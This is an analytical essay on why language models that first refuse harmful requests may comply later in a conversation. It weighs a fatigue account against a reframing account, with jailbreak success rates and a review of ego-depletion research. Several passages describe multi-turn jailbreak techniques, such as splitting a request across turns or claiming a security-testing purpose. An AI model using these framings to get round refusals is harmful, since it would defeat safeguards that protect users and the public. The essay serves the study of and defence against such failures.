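# Why language models stop refusing over a conversation: wearing down or reframing

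## How models refuse, and how refusals fail over several turns

A large language model is a program that continues text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models that their developers have trained further to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse some requests. A refusal is a reply in which the model declines to do what the user asked. Developers want refusals when, for example, someone asks for help with an attack or for instructions for self-harm.

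A model that refuses a harmful request the first time a user asks may comply several turns later in the same conversation (a turn is one user message and the model's reply to it). Attackers cause this on purpose, and ordinary users sometimes cause it by accident. The resource account explains the change as a kind of fatigue, in which the user keeps pushing until the model gives in. On this account, refusing draws on a limited capacity that use reduces and that rest or a reset restores. The reinterpretation account holds instead that the model applies the same fixed rule throughout, and that the rule gives a new answer because the conversation has changed how the model reads the request.

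### How a model learns to refuse

In pretraining, the first of two broad stages of training, the developer trains a model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. After each batch of predictions, the developer adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. After pretraining alone, the model has no settled habit of refusing. It continues a harmful question with whatever text its training documents make likely.

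Models learn to refuse in the second stage of training, called post-training. Developers train the model on requests paired with suitable replies, then have it write its own replies, which people or other models grade. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights to make highly graded replies more likely, and when a request is harmful, refusals get the high grades. The model learns this tendency to refuse from a finite set of examples, and nobody can list in advance every request it will cover.

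Developers keep adding to the recipe. Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they reply, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) credits this with helping them follow its policies and resist attempts to get round them. OpenAI also has attacker models write adversarial prompts for use in training. This seems to work, at least on the kinds of attack that OpenAI tests: in an account of Astra's development, OpenAI reported that the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. (A jailbreak is an attempt to get a model to give help that its training should make it refuse.)

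Refusal has also become less of a yes-or-no matter. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes a method called safe completions, which trains the model to be as helpful as it can within safety limits, for instance by giving a high-level answer without dangerous detail. But in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic noted that the model tended to refuse an explicit request and then supply closely related practical detail. Anyone counting failures therefore has to check what information a reply contains, even if it opens with an apology.

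### How a model produces a reply

A language model processes text that software has split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The context is all the text the model reads before it writes its next reply. It usually starts with a system prompt, which is a set of instructions from whoever runs the product, followed by the conversation so far, including the model's own replies. The model uses the context to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again for the next token. A reply that begins with an apology will probably continue as a refusal, because the apology is now part of the text the model is continuing. The software usually picks tokens partly at random, so the same context can produce a refusal on one run and compliance on another.

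A language model processes text through dozens of steps, called layers, before it outputs probabilities for the next token. At each layer, the model represents the text at each token position as a list of numbers called the hidden state, which in a large model has thousands of numbers. In the early layers, the hidden state records little more than which token is at that position. By the later layers, the hidden state at the last position contains the information the model needs to choose the next token. Researchers have found a direction in the space of hidden states, called the refusal direction, along which refused and answered requests differ.

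Information travels between positions through a step called attention. To update the hidden state at one position, the model computes a score s for each position it can look at, and turns the scores into shares:

a_j = exp(s_j) / Σ_k exp(s_k)

Here a_j is the attention weight on position j, and the sum in the denominator runs over all available positions. The update draws on each position in proportion to its weight. A large model does this many times in parallel at each layer, with different scores each time. The attention weights computed at each position sum to one, so new text can gain weight only if older text loses some.

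If all the scores were equal, a system prompt of 200 tokens would get 20% of the attention in a context of 1,000 tokens and 1% in a context of 20,000. Dilution is this loss of a passage's influence as other text takes a growing share of the attention. Real scores are far from equal, though, and a model can put most of its attention on a single sentence in a very long document. The sum-to-one rule makes dilution possible, but only experiments can show how much it affects refusals.

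### What stays fixed during a conversation

The model's weights do not change during a conversation, and the whole dispute depends on this fact. Developers change the weights in training, but the software only reads them when the model is answering users, so it processes the hundredth message in a chat with the same weights as the first. (Attention weights are a different thing despite the name, since the model computes them afresh from the text.)

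A model's key-value cache grows as a conversation goes on. For each position at each layer, the software stores a key, which helps to set the attention scores, and a value, which holds the information that position passes on. This saves recomputing every hidden state for every new token. If a model had anything like a reserve that could run low, the cache would be the place to look for it.

The model computes the cache from the text, so a fresh copy of the model given the same transcript rebuilds the same cache, apart from tiny rounding differences. In the usual design, each position can use only earlier positions, so later messages do not change the entries for earlier ones. The entries the model computed when it first refused are still in the cache ten turns later, but new positions may draw on them less.

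If a model has refused nine times and someone copies the transcript into a new session on another machine, the probabilities for the tenth reply will be the same in both sessions. People differ in this respect, because reading a record of someone else's nine refusals does not leave the reader in the state of the person who made them. Anything that "wears down" in a language model must therefore be carried by the context, which rules out a hidden store of willpower that the transcript leaves out. The resource account could still be right in another form, since a growing text could itself act like a draining reserve, through dilution or because the model has learned from human writing that people who face repeated demands tend to yield.

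A commercial chat service may drop or summarise old messages, bring in notes from other conversations, or switch to a different model partway through a conversation. The first three change the context, and the last replaces one fixed set of weights with another.

### The gap between single-turn and multi-turn failure

The standard measure of failure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with, as judged by a person or another model. Most well-known safety tests measure it on single prompts.

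The best recent comparison across companies comes from the network equipment maker Cisco. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 closed models, meaning models whose weights the developers do not publish. They sent each one 2,006 single prompts, and ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks across the whole group, in which the attacker could adapt to the model's replies. Some of their results, in per cent:

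| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15 | 88.30 | +54.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10 | 73.35 | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98 | 43.47 | +19.49 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74 | 24.68 | +21.94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74 | 23.50 | +18.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19 | 11.16 | +8.97 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05 | 7.89 | −26.16 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61 | 28.87 | −34.74 |

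The five Claude models' rates ranged from 2.19% to 3.64% on single prompts and rose to between 11.16% and 16.20% over several turns. These models were current in spring 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both released stronger ones since. Conley and Chang tested them without the system prompts and content filters that a finished product would add.

The gap is real for most of these models, but it is weak evidence about the cause because the two halves of the test used different requests. Cisco's prompt collections included attacks that the team already knew to be effective, and the single prompts included disguises such as impersonation and paraphrase. That may be why Amazon's three Nova models failed far more often on single prompts than over several turns. The Nova results would be very odd if extra turns wore down every model, but less odd if the two halves measure partly different weaknesses.

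A conversation also gives a model more chances to fail. A model that fails 2.19% of the time on each independent try will fail at least once in five tries about 10.5% of the time, which is close to the multi-turn rate for Claude Opus 4.5. This calculation assumes no wearing down or reframing. For GPT-5.4 it gives 13%, only about half of what Conley and Chang measured. Five is an arbitrary number and the replies within a conversation are not independent, so the calculation proves little about either model, but it does show how much of a gap can come from repetition alone. *MT-JailBench* (2026) gives a related warning about comparing attacks: one multi-turn method may beat another because it has better prompts, makes better decisions about when to retry or change course, or merely has a larger search budget.

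The two Grok rows are more informative because they come from one model under the same test. Switching reasoning on cut the multi-turn rate by almost 45 points, so what the model writes before it replies evidently makes a large difference to whether it keeps refusing.

Models with published weights show the same pattern, sometimes more strongly. In an earlier Cisco study of eight such models, reported by SiliconANGLE (2026), multi-turn attacks succeeded two to ten times as often as single-turn ones, with a maximum success rate of 92.78% against Mistral Large-2. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), DeepSeek-r1 resisted all 100 single-turn attacks but failed 75.7% of the time when the attacker split the request into parts over several turns, even with a monitor checking the sequence. OLMo-3.1's failure rate on the same two tests rose from zero to 5%. This kind of attack does not need to wear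 the model down, because no single part has to look like the request the model would have refused.

Developers' own tests of newer models suggest the same. Anthropic had a simulated user try to steer Claude Fable 5.1 gradually towards harm. On suicide and self-harm, the model gave a harmless reply to 99.30% of risky single prompts, but it behaved appropriately throughout in only 60% of the longer conversations, plus or minus 14 points. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the multi-turn score covers the entire conversation and penalises subtler faults, such as agreeing that self-harm brings relief in a reply that otherwise discourages it.

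The 60% rose to 94% when the model was given the system prompt from Anthropic's consumer product. The weights were the same in both conditions, so the added text must have made the difference. Anthropic's reviewers read the transcripts and observed that the model "sometimes relaxed a line it had already drawn", which sounds like wearing down. They also found it somewhat more easily swayed than its predecessor by framings that made a harmful request look legitimate, such as an academic exercise, which sounds like reinterpretation.

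### What OpenAI has said about long conversations

The idea that safeguards weaken in long conversations reached a wide public on 26 August 2025, when OpenAI published a statement responding to cases of people who had used ChatGPT during acute mental health crises. OpenAI wrote that its safeguards were more reliable in short exchanges, and that as a conversation grows "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In OpenAI's example, the model correctly refers a user to a suicide hotline the first time they talk of killing themselves, but much later in a long exchange it gives a reply that breaks the safeguards. The press reported this as an effect of conversation length. THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025), for example, said that the company's safety protocols may become less effective as conversations lengthen.

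"Degrade" is best read as meaning that safety training has less effect on the model's replies when the context is long. The training can't literally degrade during a conversation, because its result is a set of weights that don't change. This reading describes the problem well enough but doesn't identify the cause.

OpenAI's later statements are more specific. A week afterwards, the company announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would route sensitive conversations to reasoning models. In October, it estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that its latest models were over 95% reliable in long conversations, based on a test set it had chosen as likely to cause failures. If that estimate is sound, even hard, long conversations do not have to end in failure.

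By May 2026, OpenAI was describing the problem in terms of meaning. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) says the company had trained the model to notice when "earlier parts of the conversation changed the meaning of a later request". It reports that safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others, but it doesn't give the starting rates. The language is close to that of the reinterpretation account, but the failure is the reverse of a jailbreak. The model fails by ignoring earlier messages that reveal a harmless-looking request to be dangerous, whereas in a jailbreak it relies too readily on earlier messages that make a dangerous request look harmless.

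OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that models working alone for hours or days got worse at remembering instructions over long runs. Training a model to remember instructions kept it within them for longer. These were work tasks rather than conversations in which users pressed for forbidden help, so the finding applies to refusals only by analogy, though it is the kind of result one would expect from dilution.

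OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) described GPT-6 Astra as much harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol, "including across longer trajectories". In the multi-turn test behind this claim, according to the system card, an attacker gets n attempts, adapts to the model's answers, and wins if any attempt succeeds. Astra did better than earlier models against attackers that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training.

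## The two explanations stated so that they can be tested

Both explanations fit most transcripts in which a model refuses for a while and then complies. To tell them apart, we need to state each as a rule that makes predictions that could be wrong. The rules below are deliberately crude, and the numbers are invented. Both use a threshold θ and a number h, between 0 and 1, for the model's estimate of how harmful a request is.

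### A stock that refusals use up

On the resource account, the model also has a stock R, which starts at 1. It refuses a request when

h × R > θ

Each refusal lowers R by c. Each turn without a refusal counts as rest and raises R by r, up to its starting value of 1. The idea comes from ego depletion, the disputed proposal that people's self-control runs down with use.

Suppose that h = 0.9, θ = 0.5 and c = 0.1, and that a user sends the same request repeatedly. The first time, h × R is 0.9 and the model refuses. R drops to 0.9, so the second product is 0.81 and the model refuses again. It also refuses the next three times, when the products are 0.72, 0.63 and 0.54. After five refusals R is 0.5, so the product for the sixth request is 0.45 and the model complies, even though it still judges the request to be as harmful as it did at the start.

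Under this rule, milder requests succeed sooner. For example, one with h = 0.6 succeeds on the third try. Once R has fallen to 0.5, h × R cannot exceed 0.5 for any request, so a model that has just refused five requests for a phishing email would now help with anything. But if r = 0.05 and the user chats about something harmless for two turns after the fifth refusal, R rises back to 0.6 and the model refuses the sixth request too.

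Under the rule, only refusals change R, which is a problem for the account because some multi-turn attacks leave no refusals in the context. In *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran conversations of up to seven turns with five models, all now superseded. Whenever a model refused, wholly or partly, they put a harmless stand-in reply in the history instead. The models still eventually complied fully with 74.0% to 96.1% of one set of harmful requests. With no refusals in the context, R should have stayed at 1.

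A defender of the resource account could say that every borderline question the model considers uses up some of the resource, including those it answers. But then a nurse who asks a dozen legitimate questions about overdoses would also deplete it, and the defender would have to predict that the model becomes easier to misuse afterwards.

### A fixed rule and a changing estimate

On the reinterpretation account there is no stock. The model refuses request x in context C when

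h(x, C) > θ

The threshold stays the same, and only the estimate moves. Suppose a request starts with an estimate of 0.9 and the model refuses it. The conversation then gives the request a different apparent purpose, such as testing the security of the user's own company's systems. The estimate falls to 0.4 and the model complies at once, whether it has refused once before or twenty times. If the user then asks for something harmful that is unrelated to that purpose, the estimate for the new request is still 0.9 and the model refuses. If the user only repeats the original request without adding anything, the model also refuses every time, apart from random variation from sampling.

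The user's stated purpose may be a lie, but if it is true, complying is the right answer. A model's sensitivity to stated purpose also lets an honest user clear up a mistaken refusal. *Useless but Safe?* (2026), a benchmark of conversations in which users clarify what they want, found that such clarification modestly reduced safety.

The reframing account can explain too much, because whenever a model complies, someone can claim that the context must have changed its reading of the request. Even repetition alone might change that reading, since a fifth identical request could suggest sincere need or bad intent. To make the account testable, its defenders have to say beforehand which additions to the conversation should change the model's reading, or someone has to measure that reading separately from the refusal.

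A harmless question on the same topic, with no new purpose attached, should leave the estimate roughly where it was. *ALTSTEER* (2026) includes a test close to this, using a detector that reads refusal-related information from the hidden state at the last token. Harmful requests set off the detector 93.0% of the time when sent alone and 89.5% of the time after one harmless, related exchange. The drop is small, though one exchange is a very short conversation.

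Measuring the estimate separately also looks feasible. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) reported in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that models have a harmfulness direction distinct from the refusal direction. Pushing a model's hidden states along the harmfulness direction can lead it to treat a harmless instruction as harmful, while pushing them along the refusal direction tends to produce a refusal without reversing the model's judgement of harm. If this result holds up, researchers can read h from the model's hidden states, at least approximately.

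### Dilution and consistency

Dilution and the resource account are easy to confuse because both involve something that shrinks as the conversation goes on. Under dilution it is the system prompt's share of attention, while under the resource account it is a stock that refusals use up. Suppose a system prompt of 200 tokens is followed by five refused requests that take up 500 tokens in all. If every token got equal attention, the system prompt's share would be 200/700, or about 29%. Five exchanges about gardening of the same total length would leave it with the same share, but the stock would be 0.5 after the refusals and 1 after the gardening. Neutral text therefore makes refusal less likely under dilution, whereas it counts as rest under the resource account.

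*SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), which surveys 45 multi-turn attack methods and reports its own experiments, compares two similar hypotheses. The accumulation hypothesis attributes an attack's success to the volume of context, and the organisation hypothesis attributes it to how the attacker arranges harmful intent across the turns. The organisation hypothesis is close to the reinterpretation account. The accumulation hypothesis corresponds more closely to dilution because it counts all text equally, so evidence against it doesn't necessarily count against a stock that only refusals drain. One of the experiments is relevant to the stock, however, because the attacker keeps retrying a refused request with minor rewording.

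Consistency is the tendency of a model to continue the pattern of its own earlier replies. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) demonstrated it on long tasks unrelated to refusal. The researchers filled the history with artificial answers containing a chosen proportion of errors, then measured the model's accuracy at a fixed later turn. Accuracy fell as the proportion of past errors rose, and because the turn was fixed, the length of the history can't explain the drop. The effect also appeared in larger models, but not in Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong.

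Consistency predicts that a model that has just refused will be more likely to refuse again, which is the opposite of what the resource account predicts. It also predicts that a model that has complied with a borderline request will keep complying, which looks a lot like reinterpretation. Replacing the model's earlier replies with refusals, while leaving the user's messages unchanged, would help separate the two. The swap should restore refusal if consistency is the cause, but matter much less if the user's messages have changed the apparent purpose by themselves.

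A model can be consistent without repeating its refusal every time. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) got nine models to refuse a large request and then made a smaller one. Jordan suggests that the outcome depends on the scope of the first refusal. A model can grant a smaller request outside that scope without contradicting itself, but the refusal still applies if the request is for a smaller amount of the same forbidden thing.

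### What each explanation predicts

The table treats each explanation as the only one at work. In the rows about earlier turns, the model's earlier replies stay fixed and only the named feature changes.

| Test | Resource account | Reinterpretation account | Dilution | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler before the request | No harm; acts as rest | No change | Refusal weakens as filler grows | No change |
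| Repeated refusal of the same request | Next refusal less likely | No trend, unless repetition changes the apparent purpose | Slight weakening, from length alone | Next refusal more likely |
| Earlier turns in shuffled order | Little change if the number of refusals is the same | Large change if the order carried the meaning | Little change | Depends on which replies come last |
| Unrelated harmful request at the end | Model complies once the stock is low | Model refuses | Refusal weakens | Model follows the pattern of its earlier replies |
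| Reminder of the rules | No help | Helps only if it changes how the model reads the request | Helps a lot | Helps little while the earlier replies remain |
| Same content in one message | Refusal returns | No change | No change | Effect weakens |
| Does the model still represent the request as harmful when it complies? | Yes | No, or less so | Yes, if only the rules have faded | Yes |

Making an unrelated request at the end is probably the best way to distinguish the two main accounts, at least among tests that need only the model's replies. The request has to be unrelated in purpose as well as topic, so the test only works when the earlier framing is narrow, such as a claim to be a security engineer. A fictional setting in which no rules apply might cover every request, and the reinterpretation account would then also predict that unrelated requests succeed.

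The repeated-refusal test should measure how the hazard changes from one try to the next. The hazard on the sixth try, for example, is the chance of failure among conversations in which the model refused the first five. A total count of failures is less useful because it rises with extra tries even if nothing wears down. If the resource account is right, the hazard should rise. Pooling easy and hard requests biases the trend downward, because the easiest requests succeed early and the later tries are mostly of harder ones. A rising hazard would therefore be good evidence of wearing down, while a flat or falling one would be harder to interpret.

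If every refusal depletes the stock, refusing an unrelated request should make a model more likely to comply with the next one. Jordan tested this with a control in which the models first refused a request on a different topic. Compliance with the next request rose on two models, Claude Opus 5 and Opus 4.5, and fell significantly on five others. If the stock were universal, compliance should have risen on all of them.

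In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) ran the one-message test on two versions of Llama 3, an old model. They took five conversations that had led to harmful replies and gave the model each history as a single user message. The proportion of the final reply that their probes classified as harmful was nearly identical either way, and the harmful request generally still succeeded. This is evidence against a strong form of consistency, in which the model gives special weight to replies marked as its own. It is weaker evidence about the stock, because the conversations escalated gradually and contained little that would have drawn a stock down.

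Behaviour alone can't settle the last row of the table. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of encoded harmful requests, points out that a drop in refusals could mean the harm signal is intact but unused, or that it has degraded. An intact signal calls for repairing its link to refusal, while a degraded one calls for more or better safety training data. The researchers tried to determine which had happened by reading the model's hidden states, but withdrew that analysis because their probe was not good enough.

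*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) describes a workable procedure, developed for harmful requests in languages with little training text. The researchers average the hidden states for harmful prompts and for harmless ones, and call the difference between the two averages the harmfulness direction. Projecting a new prompt's hidden state onto that direction shows whether harm is still readable, and adding or removing the direction shows whether it affects refusal. They conclude that in those languages the model still represents the harm but fails to act on it. In a long conversation, the resource account predicts the same kind of failure, while the reinterpretation account predicts that the model no longer represents the request as harmful.

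Harm may still be the wrong signal to measure in a given model. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) examined four models and found that refusal depended on a harm signal in OLMo, with weaker, correlational evidence for the same in GPT-OSS. In a third model, refusal drew on broader moral content, and in the fourth, its basis was unclear. If a model doesn't base its refusals on the signal being measured, researchers can learn little about why it complied from seeing that signal hold steady.

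### The objection from fixed weights

An obvious objection to the resource account is that a model with fixed weights has nothing to use up. But the account doesn't need a physical store. A bank balance is a number computed from a list of payments. Anyone with a copy of the list can work it out and will get the same answer, and the account can still run dry. R could likewise be a number that the model computes from the context each time it replies. Leaving out rest, the formula would be

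R(C) = 1 − c × (number of refusals in C)

Attention lets later positions collect information from every earlier refusal, so a model could compute something like wearing down, perhaps having learned it from human writing about people who give in. The wearing-down explanation then claims that some variable inside the model functions as a stock, meaning a quantity that builds up or runs down over the conversation, however the model represents it.

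Other researchers already describe models in this way. Li, Zhang and colleagues treat a conversation as moving a hidden variable across a boundary between refusing and complying, and they call that variable an "analytical construct". Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, define fatigue for models with fixed weights and measure it as the model writes:

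Fatigue = 0.40 × A + 0.35 × E + 0.25 × D

A rises as the model pays less attention to the original prompt. E rises as the model's uncertainty about the next token goes above or below a normal range. D rises as the model's hidden state moves away from where it was at the end of the prompt. Each is scaled from 0 to 1. Across nine fairly small models, the index predicted declining task performance with a score of 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

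So the idea of fatigue in a model whose weights never change is not contradictory. But this index is a poor candidate for R. None of its terms concerns refusal, and with longer neutral filler the model lost attention to the prompt sooner, whereas the resource account treats filler as rest. The index mostly measures dilution and the general deterioration of long outputs.

A model may also talk about being tired without having any resource that runs down. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, gave eight mostly small or older models a version of the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait and get two. At each of 20 steps, the model chose whether to wait. The models gave in 17.6% of the time across 84,540 runs. They cited fatigue or depletion in 10.6% of the explanations they wrote just before giving in, and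 in 19.7% when they gave in late.

Bogdanov and colleagues think the models had most likely learned how people describe self-control, although we would also expect this pattern from a draining reserve. The task also gave the models a long wait to complain about by step 15. Telling a model to play a child rather than an adult multiplied its odds of giving in at any given step by 8.65, which suggests that the role mattered a great deal.

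The timing of the failures only partly fits a stock that runs down. Overall, the risk peaked at the first step, when 6.2% of runs ended, and then stayed low. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a nearly flat risk throughout. Only Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small showed a second peak late in the task, when a stock would be low. Waiting for a reward differs from refusing a harmful request, but the hazard method applies directly to refusals too.

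### Whether the accounts still differ

The functional reply creates a new difficulty, because if the model computes R from the context, then h × R also depends only on the request and the context. Someone could call this product "the model's estimate of harm" and declare the reinterpretation account correct, which would make the dispute seem to be about words.

The resource account restricts how the context can affect the decision to refuse. It splits that decision into two factors, h(x), which depends on the request x, and R(C), which depends on the context C. R(C) is the same for every request and depends only on how many refusals the context contains and how much rest came between them. Under the reinterpretation account, the context can change the estimate for one request without changing it for another.

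Take request A with h = 0.9 and request B with h = 0.8. Under the resource account, five refusals multiply both scores by 0.5, giving 0.45 and 0.40. The model would then comply with either request, and A still scores 1.125 times as high as B. If the conversation has instead given A an innocent purpose, A falls to 0.4 while B stays at 0.8, so A scores half as high as B. No value of R(C) can reverse the order this way, because multiplying two numbers by the same positive factor never changes which is larger.

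Both accounts could be partly right, in which case the model would refuse when h(x, C) × R(C) > θ. Suppose a new framing lowers the estimate h from 0.9 to 0.7, and three refusals lower R to 0.7. The framing alone would leave the product at 0.7 and the refusals alone at 0.63, so the model would refuse in either case. Together they lower it to 0.49, and the model complies. An experiment that varies only the framing, or only the number of refusals, could miss this combined effect.

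## Does human self-control run down with use?

The idea that refusals use up a supply of self-control comes from psychology, where researchers have argued for years about whether people have such a supply. *Ego depletion* (1998), by Roy Baumeister and three colleagues, proposed that making choices, controlling impulses and other acts of will may all draw on a single inner resource. Psychologists call this the strength model because it compares self-control to a muscle that tires with use and recovers with rest.

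The strength model claims that all acts of self-control draw on the same limited resource, so resisting a cake should leave someone worse at an unrelated puzzle a few minutes later. This goes further than the widely accepted view that people get worse at a task if they do it for long enough. Researchers have since used the model to explain lapses in dieting, impulsive shopping and failures to resist persuasion.

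### The two-task experiment

Nearly all the evidence comes from one experimental design. Researchers randomly assign people to a first task that demands self-control or to an easier version of it. Everyone then does the same second task, which is also supposed to need self-control. If the group given the harder version does worse on the second task, the researchers attribute the difference to depletion.

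In the best-known of the 1998 experiments, 67 students who had skipped a meal came to a laboratory that smelled of freshly baked chocolate cookies, supposedly for a study of taste. One group had to eat radishes while leaving a plate of cookies and chocolates alone. A second group could eat the chocolate, and a third saw no food. The students then tried to trace geometric figures without lifting the pencil or going over a line twice. This was impossible, and the experimenters timed how long each student kept trying. The radish group gave up after about 8 minutes on average, compared with 19 minutes for the chocolate group and 21 for the group that saw no food.

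That is a very large difference after only five minutes with the radishes. Baumeister's group took it to mean that resisting the chocolate had used up something the students needed for the puzzles. But the radish group had also had a worse time than the others, and may have felt they had already done enough for the experimenter.

### From a large effect to a very small one

Researchers compare results across different tasks using Cohen's d:

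d = (control group's average − depleted group's average) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much individuals vary. If scores follow a bell curve and d is 0.62, a randomly chosen person from the control group will outperform a randomly chosen person from the depleted group about 67% of the time. At d = 0.06 the figure is 52%, close to the 50% expected if depletion had no effect.

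In 2010, Martin Hagger and colleagues combined 198 published experiments and found an average effect size (d) of 0.62. Journals prefer positive results, so an average of published experiments can be far too high. *No Evidence of the Ego-Depletion Effect across Task Characteristics and Individual Differences* (Lurquin, Michaelson and colleagues, 2016) describes how Evan Carter and Michael McCullough checked for this. The experiments averaged only 27 people per group, and Carter and McCullough estimated that a typical one had a 55% chance of a statistically significant result, even if the published effects were accurate. About 89 of the 198 should therefore have fallen short of significance, but only 47 did. Other experiments without significant results had probably gone unpublished.

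Carter and McCullough also tried to estimate what the average would be without this bias. One method fits a line through the results:

d_i = b₀ + b₁ × SE_i

Here d_i is the effect in experiment i, and SE_i is its standard error, which is larger in smaller experiments. If small experiments get published only when they happen to find large effects, b₁ will be positive. The intercept b₀ estimates the effect in an extremely large experiment. *Cognitive Reserve?*, a review of research on cognitive capacity, reports that this correction eliminated the ego depletion effect and even reversed its sign. In a second analysis, Carter's team included unpublished studies and chose experiments more strictly. *Understanding Performance Decrements in a Letter-Canceling Task* reports that a reliable effect then remained only for scores on standardised tests.

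These corrections are rough, and other researchers have disputed them. *Testing the ego-depletion effect in optimized conditions* (Radel, Gruet and Barzykowski, 2019) cites a later meta-analysis, limited to tasks more directly tied to self-control, that still found an effect of 0.24 after correcting for bias. New experiments were a better way to settle the matter, if researchers preregistered them (filed their hypotheses and methods in advance) and published the results whatever they were.

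Hagger and Nikos Chatzisarantis, who had both worked on the 2010 meta-analysis, organised a replication in 23 laboratories with 2,141 participants. For seven and a half minutes, people watched words appear on a screen and pressed a button whenever a word contained the letter "e". The depletion group had to hold back if another vowel was next to the "e" or one letter away. Everyone then did a test that required them to ignore distracting numbers. The effect size was 0.04, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016) point out in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications, and Sifting Signal from Noise* that all but one of the laboratories had predicted a substantial effect, so it is hard to blame the result on sceptical experimenters.

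Vadillo, Gold and Osman (2018), in *Searching for the bottom of the ego well*, used data from an existing project, Many Labs 3, as another test of depletion. Participants in that project had done a series of tasks in random order, including the Stroop task and a set of anagrams. In the Stroop task, people name the ink colour of a word while ignoring the word itself, which may be the name of a different colour. Some of the anagrams were unsolvable, and participants had up to four minutes to work on the set. Among 2,062 people, those who had already done the Stroop task gave up on the anagrams only about half a second sooner than those who hadn't, after adjusting for how late in the session they reached the anagrams. The difference was far from statistically significant. Vadillo and colleagues concede that persistence with anagrams may be a poor measure of depletion, since it also changed little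 with general tiredness.

Kathleen Vohs, a long-time collaborator of Baumeister, led the largest test of the theory, with 3,531 participants in 36 laboratories. Experts on depletion proposed the tasks, and the participating laboratories rated how well the tasks would work. *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues, 2021) reports an effect of 0.06, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.14. The data were about four times as likely if there was no effect as they were under the team's alternative hypothesis of an effect around 0.30.

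Some of the detailed results give defenders a little support. The planned analysis excluded 30% of participants, more than the team had expected, for reasons such as making too many errors or using a phone. With everyone included, the effect was 0.08 and statistically significant. In the twenty laboratories that used impossible tracing puzzles like those in the radish experiment, the depleted group gave up about 27 seconds sooner on average (16.4 minutes versus 16.9). That difference was also significant, but it was much smaller than the gap of more than ten minutes in the 1998 experiment.

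Junhua Dang and colleagues found a significant effect of 0.10 in another multi-laboratory test, with 1,775 participants. If that is the true size, the early experiments were far too small to detect it reliably. An experiment with 27 people in each group would get a significant result about 6% or 7% of the time, compared with 5% if depletion did not exist.

### Were the depleting tasks too weak?

Defenders of the theory reply that the big replications did not deplete participants' self-control. In the original letter task, people first spend several minutes crossing out every "e" to build a habit that they must override when the rule changes. Hagger's version skipped this stage. Dang (2016), in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, noted that the harder version had not made people significantly more tired than the easy one. Dang also reanalysed the data from 2,058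 participants and found that, in the depletion group but not the control group, those who reported putting more effort into the first task did worse on the second.

This is a reasonable objection to the 2016 study, but the reanalysis is weaker evidence than it looks. The experimenters assigned the tasks at random, but not how much effort people felt they had made. People who struggle with a hard letter task may also struggle with a hard attention test, and they would not stand out on an easy letter task. Of the four ratings Dang checked (effort, difficulty, fatigue and frustration), only effort showed the pattern.

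The 36-laboratory project is a better test of the objection. Its letter task restored the habit-forming stage. In the other 16 laboratories, people spent five minutes writing a story, and the depletion group had to avoid any word containing the letters A or N. That group reported much more effort and difficulty (d = 3.09, a very large difference by the standards of psychology), but the difference between the groups on the second task was only d = 0.01.

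Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, accept that the writing task required self-control, but they do not see why self-control would help with the second task. In that task, participants guessed things like the number of seeds in a watermelon and earned points for answers close to those of an earlier sample. They also suspect that crossing out letters for 15 minutes was boring enough to deplete the control group, and they doubt that persisting with an unsolvable puzzle counts as good performance.

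They are probably right that the watermelon test doesn't measure self-control. But depletion researchers had already reported positive results with the same test, and experts in the field proposed it for the project. If it doesn't measure self-control, those earlier results don't support the theory either. The same applies to the unsolvable puzzles, which the radish experiment relied on. The objection therefore removes more evidence for the theory than against it.

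Two other experiments used stronger methods. Radel and colleagues had people do a demanding or an easy version of the Stroop task for an hour, and measured their ability to suppress a different automatic response before and after. In the first experiment, with 82 people, the time they needed to overcome that response rose from 17 to 25 milliseconds in the demanding group and did not change significantly in the easy group, as the theory predicts. But the demanding group had started out faster, so part of the change may have been a drift back towards the average. In the second experiment, 52 people did both versions, which controls better for individual differences, and the effect did not appear.

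In *Self-Control Following Prior Exertion*, Mlynski, Roth and colleagues (2025) tested 172 people and used blood pressure to track mental effort, rather than relying on self-reports alone. Both the blood pressure readings and the participants' ratings indicated that the first task was depleting, but people performed the same on the second task whether or not they had done the depleting one.

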